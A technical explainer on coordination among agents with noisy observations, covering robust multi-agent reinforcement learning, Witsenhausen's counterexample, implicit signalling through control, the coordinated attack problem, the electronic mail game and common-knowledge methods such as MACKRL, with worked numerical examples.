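A simple calculation shows where a loss of accuracy would come from. Suppose a teammate's position varies around her usual place with variance 1, and the sensor's error has variance 3. An agent's estimate starts at the usual place and moves a fraction w of the way towards the sensor's reading. Its expected squared error is (1 − w)² with a perfect sensor and (1 − w)² + 3w² with the noisy one.

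| Trust in the reading, w | Perfect sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under noise, the best value is 1/4. An agent that has learned this value is too cautious when the sensor is perfect, so it performs worse than it could. It can avoid this only if it can tell how good the sensor is, for example because noisy readings jump about from step to step.

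The 2026 results show that agents can become robust without performing worse in undisturbed conditions, but mostly where this trade-off is weak. In Ahmed's tests, undisturbed success went from 95.8% to 96.7%, or from 115 to 116 agents out of 120. Rounding could undo the attacks in those tests, so there was nothing to trade off. Qu and colleagues found that robust training sometimes even improved results in the training environment, but they tested it on simulated heating and cooling of buildings, where the disturbances were changes in climate and season. SIGMA scored just over one point below HYGMA without noise and stayed well ahead of QMIX. None of these tests isolates the case where teammates must observe one another through a sensor that loses information.

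### When agents learn to ignore one another

It makes sense for an observer to trust a poor reading less, but when it is reading another agent's signals, this caution can reinforce itself. The less the observer responds, the less the signaller gains from signalling, and once the signaller stops, the observer has no signals to read. In the card game, the pair ends up playing safe, as it can after too much random exploration, and may keep doing so even if the sensor later improves.

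A penalty for inconsistent actions carries a similar risk. If the disturbances in training are large enough to erase a teammate from an observation or add a false one, a policy must ignore teammates to act the same way in every case.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) deliberately makes agents depend less on their teammates, to protect the team from members that malfunction. It subtracts λ I(h; a) from the reward, where I(h; a) is the number of bits of information that the agents' histories give about their actions. The method was tested in StarCraft and with a robot swarm by disturbing teammates' actions rather than other agents' observations of them. It made teams more robust to the worst actions of faulty members, and a well-chosen λ didn't hurt normal performance.

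Too large a λ would also end useful signalling. Under the card game's convention, each player's action reveals one bit about that player's history, so the convention is worth 10 − 2λ. The safe strategy uses no information and is worth 8. If λ is above one point per bit, playing safe is better than the convention even if nobody ever misreads anything.

Randomising the world, unlike adding noise to observations, encourages agents to rely on what they see. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the drones' mass, thrust and starting positions in training so that they can't succeed by memorising a sequence of commands. To keep agents watching one another, a designer could similarly vary their teammates' behaviour, and add observation noise only after the agents have learned to use what they see.

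A team whose members ignore one another's signals can look perfectly robust to noise, but the shuffle test can detect this. Shuffling the signals between card games lowers the signalling pair's score from 10 points to 5 and leaves the safe pair's at 8. A tester should run this test without noise on both the noise-trained team and a team trained with clear observations. If shuffling hurts only the team trained with clear observations, the noise-trained team has learned to ignore its members' signals. Li and colleagues found that robustness carries over poorly between types of disturbance, so a team trained against one fault may not withstand others.

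Few experiments add noise only to information about a teammate. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) did so in a food-collecting game where an agent receives a description of its teammate's goal. The researchers raised the noise in this description from a starting level of 0.05, and in a separate comparison they removed the description entirely. They tested two versions of their method, GRILL and GRILL-M, and expected GRILL-M's learned representations to capture the teammate's goal. GRILL-M's advantage was larger when the description was noisier. An agent that can infer its teammate's goal from the teammate's actions has less need of a reliable description.

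## Sending information through a noisy physical system

Training can prepare an observer for noisy observations, but the agent being watched can also help by moving in ways that are easy to read despite the noise. Exaggerating a movement in volleyball, for example, makes it clearer but takes extra effort. Since 1968, control theorists have mostly used one small problem to study how much effort is worthwhile and which movements give the most clarity for it.

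### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In that year Hans Witsenhausen described a task for two controllers that act one after the other. Picture a trolley on a long rail that should end up at the zero mark. The first controller knows exactly where the trolley is, but every push costs effort. The second can move the trolley any distance for free, but sees it through fog. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, state the problem as follows:

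- The trolley starts at X₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- The first controller sees X₀ and pushes by U₁, so the trolley moves to X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
- The second controller sees Y = X₁ + N, where N is normal noise with variance 1.
- The second controller moves the trolley back by U₂, which leaves it at X₂ = X₁ − U₂.
- The team pays k² E[U₁²] + E[X₂²], where k sets the price of the first controller's pushes.

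The second controller should subtract its best estimate of X₁, so the final error equals the error in that estimate. The first controller's job is therefore to put the trolley where the second can locate it.

The movements add up linearly, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal, so a single controller's best strategy would be linear, and people expected the same for two. Here a linear strategy means that the first controller multiplies the starting position by a fixed number α, which costs

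k²(1 − α)²σ² + α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²).

The standard test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Leaving the trolley alone (α = 1) gives a cost of 25/26, or about 0.96, because the second controller observes the trolley's position with noise. Pushing it to zero (α = 0) gives a cost of 1. The best linear strategy is hardly better than leaving the trolley alone.

Witsenhausen's alternative was to push the trolley to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. The second controller then only has to distinguish two points ten units apart, and with noise of standard deviation 1 it picks the wrong one about three times in ten million. The table breaks down the cost of each strategy. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) gives the figures for the last two.

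| Strategy (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Pushing | Final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the trolley alone | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Push it to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best linear strategy | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two points | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Four steps on each side of zero | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

*A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014) lists a cost of 0.961852 for the best linear strategy. That must be slightly too high, since doing nothing is also a linear strategy and has a lower cost.

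A linear strategy does badly because it stretches or shrinks all positions by the same factor. Neighbouring positions stay neighbours, so the fog makes them hard to tell apart unless the first controller pushes nearly everything to zero. The two-point strategy leaves gaps that the trolley never occupies. Like unused hints in a card game's code, these gaps help the receiver correct errors, since the second controller can adjust its reading to the nearest permitted point.

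Two points are too few, because the first controller has to push many trolleys a long way. With more points, each push is shorter but the second controller makes more errors. These errors make up almost a fifth of the total cost in the four-step strategy, so a team that never misreads a signal is probably pushing the trolleys too far.

Mehmetoglu and colleagues added a fifth step, which lowered the cost only in the sixth decimal place. Lu and Li proved that whenever linear strategies are not optimal, no optimal strategy belongs to a very broad class of formulas, which includes any finite set of steps. Simple strategies may still come extremely close to the optimal cost.

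They also found exactly when nonlinear strategies outperform linear ones. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear strategy is always best. For larger σ, a nonlinear strategy is better whenever k is below a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. The standard case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, which is far below the threshold of about 1.98.

### How far apart to put the signals

The advantage can be more than a thousandfold when the starting position is very uncertain and the penalty for pushing is small. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, give a case with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear strategy has a cost of about 1, while pushing the trolley to the nearest of a row of points 9.92 units apart has a cost of 0.00089. They also proved that no strategy can have a cost below 0.00032, so the row of points is within a factor of three of the best possible.

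A short calculation shows where the 9.92 comes from. If the points are Δ apart, the trolley starts at a roughly even spread of distances from its nearest point, and pushing costs k²Δ²/12 on average. The second controller picks the wrong neighbour when the noise exceeds Δ/2 in either direction, and is then off by Δ. The total is approximately

k²Δ²/12 + 2Q(Δ/2)Δ²,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

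| Spacing Δ | Pushing (ten-thousandths) | Misreading (ten-thousandths) | Total (ten-thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 45.9 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| 9.92 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 8.9 |
| 11 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Placing the points slightly too close together raises the cost far more than placing them slightly too far apart, so the optimal spacing performs badly if the noise is stronger than expected. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the formula gives a cost of about 0.094 for a spacing of 9.92 units, roughly a hundred times the planned value. With a spacing of 15, the cost would be 0.0019 under normal noise and 0.0020 under the stronger noise. A designer who isn't sure how good the sensor is should therefore choose a spacing wider than the calculated optimum. Under the stronger noise, even the 9.92-unit spacing is better than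 leaving the trolley alone, which would have a cost of about 2.25.

Taking a second reading can reduce the amount of pushing needed. If the trolley stands still long enough for the second controller to take two readings with independent errors, their average has half the variance of a single reading. The points can then be about 30% closer together, and the total cost halves.

### Whether a message channel makes signalling unnecessary

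The control theorist John Doyle doubted that any of this matters in practice, because if the first controller could send the position over a radio link, nobody would need to encode it in the trolley. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, report this objection and agree that linear strategies are optimal again when the link is fast, perfectly reliable and unlimited in capacity, but reply that no real link is like that. They cite a result by Nuno Martins, who added a noisy link and found cases where a nonlinear strategy that ignored the link did better than linear strategies that used it.

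Doyle's other objection was to assuming normal noise and average costs. Linear strategies are also best under a different criterion, which allows arbitrary noise and measures the error relative to the size of the noise. Grover and Sahai answer that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise can get. If it never exceeds a, the first controller can use points 2a apart, and the second never makes a mistake. The team's cost is then at most k²a², however uncertain the starting position is. For uniformly distributed noise with variance 1, a is √3, so with k = 0.01 the cost is at most 0.0003.

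A companion paper, *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010), describes how to communicate through a limited link and the trolley together. Sending the trolley's position as accurately as the link allows is wasteful, because the second controller can already see roughly where the trolley is. The link should carry only the detail about its position that the fog hides.

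For example, the points could be at 0, 5, 10 and 15, coloured red, blue, red and blue. The first controller pushes the trolley to 10 and sends one bit, "red", which alone would not distinguish 10 from 0. The second controller sees the trolley at 7.2. From this view alone it would choose 5, the nearest point, but 5 is blue, so it correctly chooses 10, the nearest red point. The bit doubles the distance between the points the second controller could confuse. Equivalently, the points can be half as far apart with the same reliability, which cuts the pushing cost to a quarter.

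This answers the claim that a link makes signalling useless, but Doyle's point is still partly right. Each further bit cuts the effort spent on pushing to a quarter, so five bits reduce it about a thousandfold. Grover and Sahai also note that signalling through the system has no advantage when a perfect link delivers information before the physical effect arrives. Signalling by movement matters most for teams whose link is poor, jammed or absent.

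### A leader that signals through its controls

Grover and Sahai separate two difficulties in Witsenhausen's problem. The physical system serves as the channel, and the message, the trolley's position, changes with every push. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study a problem with only the first difficulty. A leader and a follower jointly steer a system to a target that only the leader knows. The target stays fixed, so the leader knows exactly what it has to convey.

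Both agents see the state of the system perfectly at every step. The noise is in the dynamics, like gusts that push the trolley after the agents have acted. The follower can't distinguish the leader's push from a gust using one reading, but it gets a new reading at every step.

The state changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁vₜ + B₂qₜ + wₜ,

where v is the leader's input, q is the follower's and w is the random disturbance. At each step, the scheme works like this:

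1. Both agents calculate the inputs that would be best if the follower's current estimate of the target were correct. The leader does this too, although it knows better.
2. The leader adds a signal proportional to the follower's remaining error.
3. The follower predicts the new state without the signal and subtracts the prediction from what it sees. The remainder is the signal's effect plus the disturbance.
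4. The follower uses the remainder to correct its estimate. The leader sees the same states, does the same calculation, and so knows the follower's new error.

In one dimension, let both agents' pushes move the trolley by their full amount. Let Σ be the variance of the follower's error e, S the variance of the signal and W the variance of the disturbance. The signal is √(S/Σ) · e, and the follower multiplies the remainder by √(ΣS)/(S + W) to get its correction. The variance of its error then falls to

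Σ / (1 + S/W).

Take S = 9 and W = 3, so the signal-to-noise ratio S/W is 3 and each step divides the variance by 4. Before the start, the follower knows only that the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 12. The actual target is 16. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each agent plan to push the trolley a quarter of the way to the estimated target at every step, instead of using the optimal inputs.

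| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley's position | 0 | 3 |
| Follower's estimate of the target | 0 | 9 |
| Planned push, both agents together | 0 | 3 |
| Leader's signal | 16 × 1/4 = 4 | 7 × 1/2 = 3.5 |
| Random disturbance | −1 | 0.5 |
| New position | 3 | 10 |
| New position minus prediction | 3 − 0 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Follower's correction | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |
| New estimate of the target | 9 | 15 |

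After two steps the follower is off by 1. The standard deviation of its error has fallen from 12 to 6 and then to 3.

The follower learns so quickly because the leader magnifies the remaining error. The leader sent a quarter of the error in the first step and half in the second. If it had kept sending a quarter of the target's position, the follower could only have averaged out the disturbances, and would have needed five steps to reach a standard deviation of 3. Magnifying the error brings the standard deviation below 0.4 in five steps.

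Chen and Gündüz prove that this works in general. If the leader can push the system in every direction and the signal-to-noise ratio is always at least some r > 0, the total variance after t steps is at most Σ₀/(1 + r)ᵗ, where Σ₀ is its starting value. If the leader can push only in some directions, it sends the parts of the target in turn, and the error shrinks with every full round.

Their summary requires only that the signal stay positive at every step, which isn't enough. If the signal-to-noise ratio in the example started at 3 and halved at each step, the variance would never fall below about 4.2. In practice the leader should still let the signal fade, because the signal disturbs the system and a small remaining error does little harm.

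They tested the scheme in simulations with four-dimensional states. A leader working alone typically had more than twice the cost of a team whose follower learned the target at the start through a perfect message. When the signal's strength was optimised, the signalling team's cost came close to that of the team with the message. A simple rule that weakened the signal by 12% at each step also did well. The follower learned the target faster under this rule than with the optimised signal, but the cost was higher because the strong early signals disturbed the system. In a second system, which the leader could not steer to the target alone, the signalling teams' costs were again close to that of the team with the message.

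The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a leader that simply heads for the target. The follower could learn the target from that movement without any added signal. In the worked example, the first signal of 4 equals the push the leader would have made by moving a quarter of the way to 16. The follower in the leader-only test did nothing and inferred nothing, so the experiments show that learning the target is valuable, but not how much of the gain requires a deliberate signal. Chen and Gündüz give up the leader's push toward the target partly because the mathematics is simpler without it.

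The scheme also depends heavily on perfect observation. If the follower misreads the trolley's position after the first step as 4 instead of 3, it estimates the target at 12. The leader believes the follower's estimate is 9, so it sends a correction for an error of 7 when the real error is 4. Chen and Gündüz leave noisy observations to future work and say it is unclear whether exchanging them would help. A team whose observations are noisy or delayed therefore can't rely on the convergence result.

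### The price of a bit

In both problems, the information concerns the task, so a push that informs the teammate may also help directly. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, calculate how much reward an agent gives up to send an arbitrary message. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, the single-agent model in which the agent sees the full state. A second agent sees the states but not the actions, and tries to read the message from the states.

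An agent that takes the same best action whenever it is in a given state can't send anything. To send a message, it must sometimes choose differently. The highest rate at which it can send information reliably is the largest value of

I(X; S⁺ | S),

the mutual information between its action X and the next state S⁺, given the current state S. If the agent must also keep its average reward above some floor, the best rate is the solution of a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Wu and colleagues prove that the curve of rate against reward is concave, which means that the first bits are the cheapest.

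A small example shows the shape of this curve. An agent chooses between an action worth 1 point and one worth nothing, and the next state shows which it took. In the noisy version, the state shows the wrong action one time in ten.

| Share of worse actions | Average reward | Bits per step, no noise | Bits per step, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
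| 25% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

When there is no noise, giving up 5% of the reward allows more than a quarter of the maximum rate. Noise cuts the rate at that reward by more than half, and giving up more reward never raises it to 1 bit.

These limits apply to infinitely long messages. For short messages, Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to turn messages into actions and to recover the messages afterward. In a ball-catching game without noise, the agent sent 0.2 bits per step without errors while its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. If the designer accepted one wrong bit in ten thousand, the reward fell only to 1.6. With random transitions, the agent sent less information at the same reliability.

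At 0.2 bits per step, sending one bit takes five steps and loses 5 × 0.16 = 0.8 points, or 0.3 points if occasional errors are allowed. Signalling is worthwhile only if the teammate can use the bit to gain more than that. The experiments don't test this, because the messages were random and the receiver had no task to use them for. Signalling is also slow. Naming one of eight meeting points takes three bits, or 15 steps, and by then the teammate may have worked it out from the agent's ordinary movements.

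### Redundancy as a defence

Wider gaps protect a signal against noise, and so does repeating it. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) showed that agents can discover this for themselves. The agents communicated through messages rather than movements. A speaker saw a picture and sent ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and a listener had to pick out the picture from a set of candidates. Noise blanked out each symbol with a fixed probability. The speaker never learned which symbols had got through, only whether the listener had chosen correctly.

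| Share of correct choices among 4,096 pictures | No symbols blanked | Half blanked on average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Trained with half the symbols blanked | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The noise-trained agents spread the information over the whole message, so no symbol was essential. They did about as well with five symbols missing as the other agents did with one missing.

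This robustness did not make the agents perform worse when the channel was clear, because their messages could carry more information than the task needed. Five symbols are enough to distinguish 3.2 million pictures, and the collection held about a million. Missing symbols were also easier to handle than misread ones, because the listener could see which symbols were missing. When Vital and colleagues added noise to the pictures instead, the agents trained with blanked symbols did no better than the others, so their redundancy protected only the messages.

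Agents that signal by moving seldom have spare capacity to repeat a message. In the ball-catching game, sending every bit twice would raise the loss per bit from 0.8 points to 1.6.

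## Deciding when agents can assume they saw the same thing

Repeating a signal makes it more likely to arrive, but the sender still can't be sure that it did. This matters when an action helps only if everyone takes it. Suppose two robots have to lift a heavy crate together, and the crate tips over if only one of them lifts. A robot that sees the signal to lift has to judge whether its partner also saw the signal, and whether its partner expects it to lift.

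### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this difficulty in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing the message arrived, so General B sends a confirmation. B knows A is waiting for it, so B won't attack without knowing the confirmation arrived, and so on.

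*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose a plan guarantees one once k messages have arrived. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would also attack if it hadn't. The other general must then attack too, because under the plan neither attacks alone. So k − 1 messages would have been enough, and by the same argument k − 2, and so on down to none. But the generals have no plan to attack without any messages.

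The generals lack common knowledge. If Eφ means that everyone knows the fact φ, then φ is common knowledge when

Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ, … are all true.

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals need every level to guarantee a joint attack. If neither general ever attacks alone, an attacking general knows that both are attacking, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

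They also prove that when any message may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge without any messages. Generals with a shared clock both know at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, so they could coordinate an attack by agreeing on a time before they parted.

### What delay prevents and what it still allows

Uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. In an example from Halpern and Moses, two robots called R2 and D2 have a perfectly reliable link, but a message takes either no time or exactly one second. R2 sends a message without a time stamp. After one second, R2 knows that D2 has it. D2 can't tell when R2 sent it, so D2 has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. R2 can't be sure that D2 has finished waiting until two seconds after sending. Every further level of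 "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so the robots never reach common knowledge.

Uncertainty about the delay causes the problem, not the delay itself. If messages always took exactly one second and both robots knew it, they would have common knowledge of each message one second after it was sent. For less predictable links, Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of shared knowledge, each of which supports a looser kind of coordination.

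| How messages arrive | What the agents can guarantee |
|---|---|
| After a known, fixed delay | Acting at the same moment |
| Within a known time, with time stamps and a shared clock | Acting at the same moment |
| Within a known time, with time stamps and slightly different clocks | Acting at the same clock reading |
| Within a known interval of one another | Acting within that interval of one another |
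| Eventually, with no time limit | Everyone acts eventually |
| Possibly never | None of these, unless it was possible without messages |

For the third row, suppose a message arrives within two seconds and the clocks differ by at most one second. R2 sends a message stamped 10:00:00, and each robot acts when its own clock shows 10:00:03. D2 must have the message by then, and the robots act at most one second apart. That is close enough to lift most crates together, but perhaps not to catch a ball between them.

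Strictly speaking, people can't gain common knowledge of anything new, because two listeners never understand a sentence at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses argue that agents can often safely act as if they had common knowledge, provided that nothing they observe will ever contradict that assumption. A lost message is more serious than a tiny difference in timing, because it can leave one agent acting alone.

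### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that coordination can fail even when players only want a good average payoff, rather than the guarantee the generals insist on. The version below follows *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996), but with robots instead of generals. The gain of 2 and the loss of 4 come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

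The crate is bolted to the floor half the time, and only the first robot can see whether it is. A robot earns 2 if both lift a free crate, loses 4 if it lifts a bolted crate or lifts alone, and gets 0 if it waits. For now, each robot maximizes only its own payoff. If the crate is free, the first robot automatically sends a message. The second automatically confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

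| What happened | Messages sent by first robot | Messages sent by second robot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate is bolted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First robot's first message got lost | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Second robot's first message got lost | 1 | 1 | 0.00495 |
| First robot's second message got lost | 2 | 1 | 0.00490 |

The table continues in the same way forever. Coordination now unravels from the top:

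1. If the second robot has received nothing, the crate is bolted with probability 0.5/0.505, or 99%, so it waits.
2. Suppose the first robot has sent one message and had no reply. Either its message got lost or the reply did. The probability that its own message got lost is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00495) ≈ 0.5025, slightly more than half, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. In that case its partner is waiting. Lifting therefore earns at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4 ≈ −1.02, and the first robot waits too.
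3. Suppose the second robot has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The probability that its confirmation got lost is again 0.5025. If it did, the first robot has had no reply and is waiting, so the second robot also waits.
4. The same reasoning applies after every further message.

On average, 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, yet neither robot ever lifts. A more reliable link doesn't help, because with loss probability ε, the chance that a robot's own last message got lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half.

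### How much shared belief is enough

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with probability. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define an event as common p-belief if every agent thinks it at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that all of them think so, and so on without end. Morris and Shin report that in games with finitely many players and actions, players who can coordinate when they have common knowledge of the game can nearly do so with common p-belief, provided p is close enough to 1.

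In the crate game, lifting is worthwhile if the partner lifts with probability at least 4/(2 + 4) = 2/3. The robots therefore need common p-belief that the crate is free, with p at least 2/3. Exchanging confirmations never raises p above 0.4975, because each robot always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its partner is one message behind. However many levels of knowledge they have, even 99, the next level is less likely than not.

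Without confirmations, the first robot sends one message and the exchange ends. The first robot believes with probability 0.99 that the message arrived. If the message did arrive, the second robot knows that the crate is free and that the first robot is 99% confident of the message's arrival. The robots then have common 0.99-belief that the crate is free, and each does well to lift if it expects the other to. The confirmations prevented coordination because a robot that didn't receive an expected confirmation had a reason for doubt.

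High shared belief helps less when there are many ways to coordinate. In Morris and Shin's model, players choose from a continuous range of actions and want to match one another, but the best action to match on depends on the circumstances. Even if p is close to 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the same action in all circumstances.

### When the robots share one reward

Rubinstein's players each maximize their own payoff, whereas the agents in a Dec-POMDP share one. Morris and Shin show that sharing a payoff makes coordination much easier, because the agents can all follow a rule that is good for the team. In the crate game, the first robot should lift whenever the crate is free, and the second whenever it has received at least one message. Both should ignore the confirmations. The team then averages 0.5 × (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4) = 0.97 points, compared with 1 point over a perfect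 link.

Under the rule, the first robot lifts even when it has had no reply and its partner is probably waiting. With a shared reward, this is the right choice, because if the first robot waited, its partner might lift alone.

| First robot's choice after no reply | Partner lifts (0.4975) | Partner waits (0.5025) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | −4 | −1.02 |
| Wait, own payoff only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
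| Wait, shared payoff | −4 | 0 | −1.99 |

The rule does better than never lifting as long as fewer than one message in three gets lost. The card players' convention has the same kind of break-even point. Sending the first message twice would also help, raising the average to 0.9997 if the two copies get lost independently.

Never lifting is still person-by-person optimal, since a robot whose partner always waits can only lose by lifting. A team that learns by trial and error can therefore get stuck never lifting. Morris and Shin also note that designers often want a guaranteed minimum and not just a good average, and no rule under which the robots sometimes lift can guarantee that neither ever lifts alone.

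### Seeing an event together

A message usually reaches one agent at a time, but several agents can see an action or event at once, and they may also see one another watching it. Halpern and Moses use a well-known puzzle to show how much difference this makes. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father tells them both that at least one of them is muddy, which each already knew. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both answer yes.

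If each child had been told privately that at least one of them was muddy, Alice could not have learned anything from Bob's "no", because she would not have known whether Bob had been told. Interpreting a teammate's action can therefore depend on having seen an earlier event together.

Agents that see an event together don't have to work through endless levels of knowledge. Halpern and Moses also define common knowledge as a state X in which everyone knows both φ and that they are in state X:

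X = E(φ and X).

Two robots that face each other with a lamp between them can assume they both saw it light up if both know that their cameras never fail.

Real cameras sometimes fail. Suppose a lamp signals that the crate is free, each robot misses the signal one time in ten, and every robot that sees the signal tries to lift the crate. The team earns 2 if all the robots try, loses 4 if only some do, and gets 0 if none do. The table compares independent misses with misses that have a common cause, such as smoke that hides the lamp from everyone.

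| Robots needed | All see it, independent misses | Only some see it, independent misses | Average payoff, independent misses | Average payoff, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 18% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 0.38 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 66% | 34% | −0.06 | 1.80 |

With independent misses, a team of four would do better never to lift. Smoke does less harm than separate camera faults because a robot that sees the lamp can be sure that the others do too. Coles and Shorrer make a similar point in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game*, where players may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated. A designer should therefore measure how often agents miss an event together, as well as how often each one misses it.

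Watching has a disadvantage too, since seeing a signal doesn't send back an acknowledgment. An agent that signals by moving learns whether its teammate noticed only if it can see the teammate looking or reacting.

### Acting jointly only on what everyone can see

In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) present MACKRL, a training method that uses what agents can see in common. They assume that each agent correctly sees everything in its field of view, and that all agents know one another's fields of view. If the members of a group can all see one another, their common knowledge is whatever lies in all their fields of view. If any member can't see another, the group has no common knowledge of this kind. An agent that watches two teammates from outside their view therefore has no such common knowledge with them, even if it sees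 everything they see.

This matters because private information can make an agent unpredictable. An agent that changes course because of an enemy that only it can see may upset a teammate's plan. MACKRL therefore learns three levels of policy:

1. A pair selector divides the team into pairs, using only what is common knowledge to the whole team.
2. Each pair has a controller that uses what is common knowledge to the two agents. It either chooses an action for both or leaves the choice to each of them.
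3. If it leaves the choice to them, each agent acts on everything it has seen.

The agents need no central computer during operation, because both members of a pair can run the same controller on the same information and get the same answer, as with the coordinator in the common-information approach. The number of possible pairings grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 10,395 for 11 agents, but limiting the selector to a random subset reduced performance only modestly.

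Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first tested MACKRL in a one-step game for two agents. A coin toss chose between two payoff tables. Sometimes both agents saw the result and each knew that the other had. Otherwise, each saw it or missed it independently. MACKRL did as well as independent agents when there was no common knowledge, and as well as a central controller when every sighting was common knowledge. In between, it did better than both independent agents and a joint policy that used only common knowledge, but worse than the central controller.

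In three StarCraft battles, MACKRL learned faster and finished with a higher win rate than a method with the same kind of critic but no common-knowledge policies. It also learned faster than QMIX, then the leading method, but ended with a similar win rate. In one battle, the pair controllers learned to let agents choose their actions individually mostly when few enemies were in the pair's common view, and to choose joint actions when many were.

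Noise undermines the method because the two agents may run the same controller on different information. To disagree less often, they can share a random number, generated from a seed agreed in advance. Suppose the controller would choose left with probability 0.6 given what the first agent saw, and 0.5 given what the second saw. Each agent goes left if the random number, between 0 and 1, is below its probability. They then disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens one time in ten, compared with half the time if they used separate random numbers.

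The researchers tested this in the one-step game by randomly flipping the bit that indicated to each agent whether the sighting was common knowledge. Performance fell gradually as flips became more frequent. They take this as evidence that MACKRL suits real robots with noisy sensors, but they tested errors only in that bit, in a game that ends after one move. The StarCraft agents had limited views but saw everything within them correctly. As the researchers acknowledge, the method guarantees matching decisions only if observations contain no random errors.

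### Falling back to a safe action

MACKRL's agents act individually when they have too little common knowledge to act jointly. In the crate game, the shared-payoff table shows that waiting, an individual action, is safe only if the partner also waits. A designer can reduce this risk by lowering the penalty for acting alone. For example, each robot could lift slowly and put the crate down if the others don't join in. If a partial lift then lost the team 0.5 points instead of 4, the team of four with independent misses would average 1.14 points instead of −0.06. This works only if a robot can see quickly enough that the others aren't lifting.

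### Training agents that know different things

The remaining option is to train agents for situations where they have different information. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* does this for agents that disagree about the task, such as how much each choice is worth. It treats the true task as part of the hidden state and each agent's inaccurate description of it as a private observation, which makes the problem an ordinary Dec-POMDP. The agents no longer need common knowledge of the task, only of how likely each task is and how errors arise.

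The simplest test has three levers with random values that average 5 points. Two agents earn a lever's value if they pull the same one and lose 2 points if they don't, but each sees the values with its own random errors. In a longer version they play 16 rounds, and after each round they see, without error, which lever the other pulled.

In the noise training experiments, agents trained with varied noise levels could use a partner's better information, while those trained at fixed levels couldn't. The lever games show that they did this by learning from the partner's choices. In the longer game, when one agent saw the true values and the other's errors had a standard deviation of 5, the pair did about as well as if both had seen the true values. In the one-round game, varied training made almost no difference because neither agent could learn from the other's choice.

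Another test is closer to the problem of judging what a teammate can see. Two agents on opposite sides of a barrier earn points if they stand on matching squares and each correctly guesses the other's secret token. Squares further from the barrier are worth more, but an agent can read its partner's token only if the partner is within view. Each agent knows how far it can see and is given an estimate of its partner's range that is correct half the time and otherwise off by one or two columns. Agents trained with this uncertainty coordinated well with partners whose range of view differed from their own.

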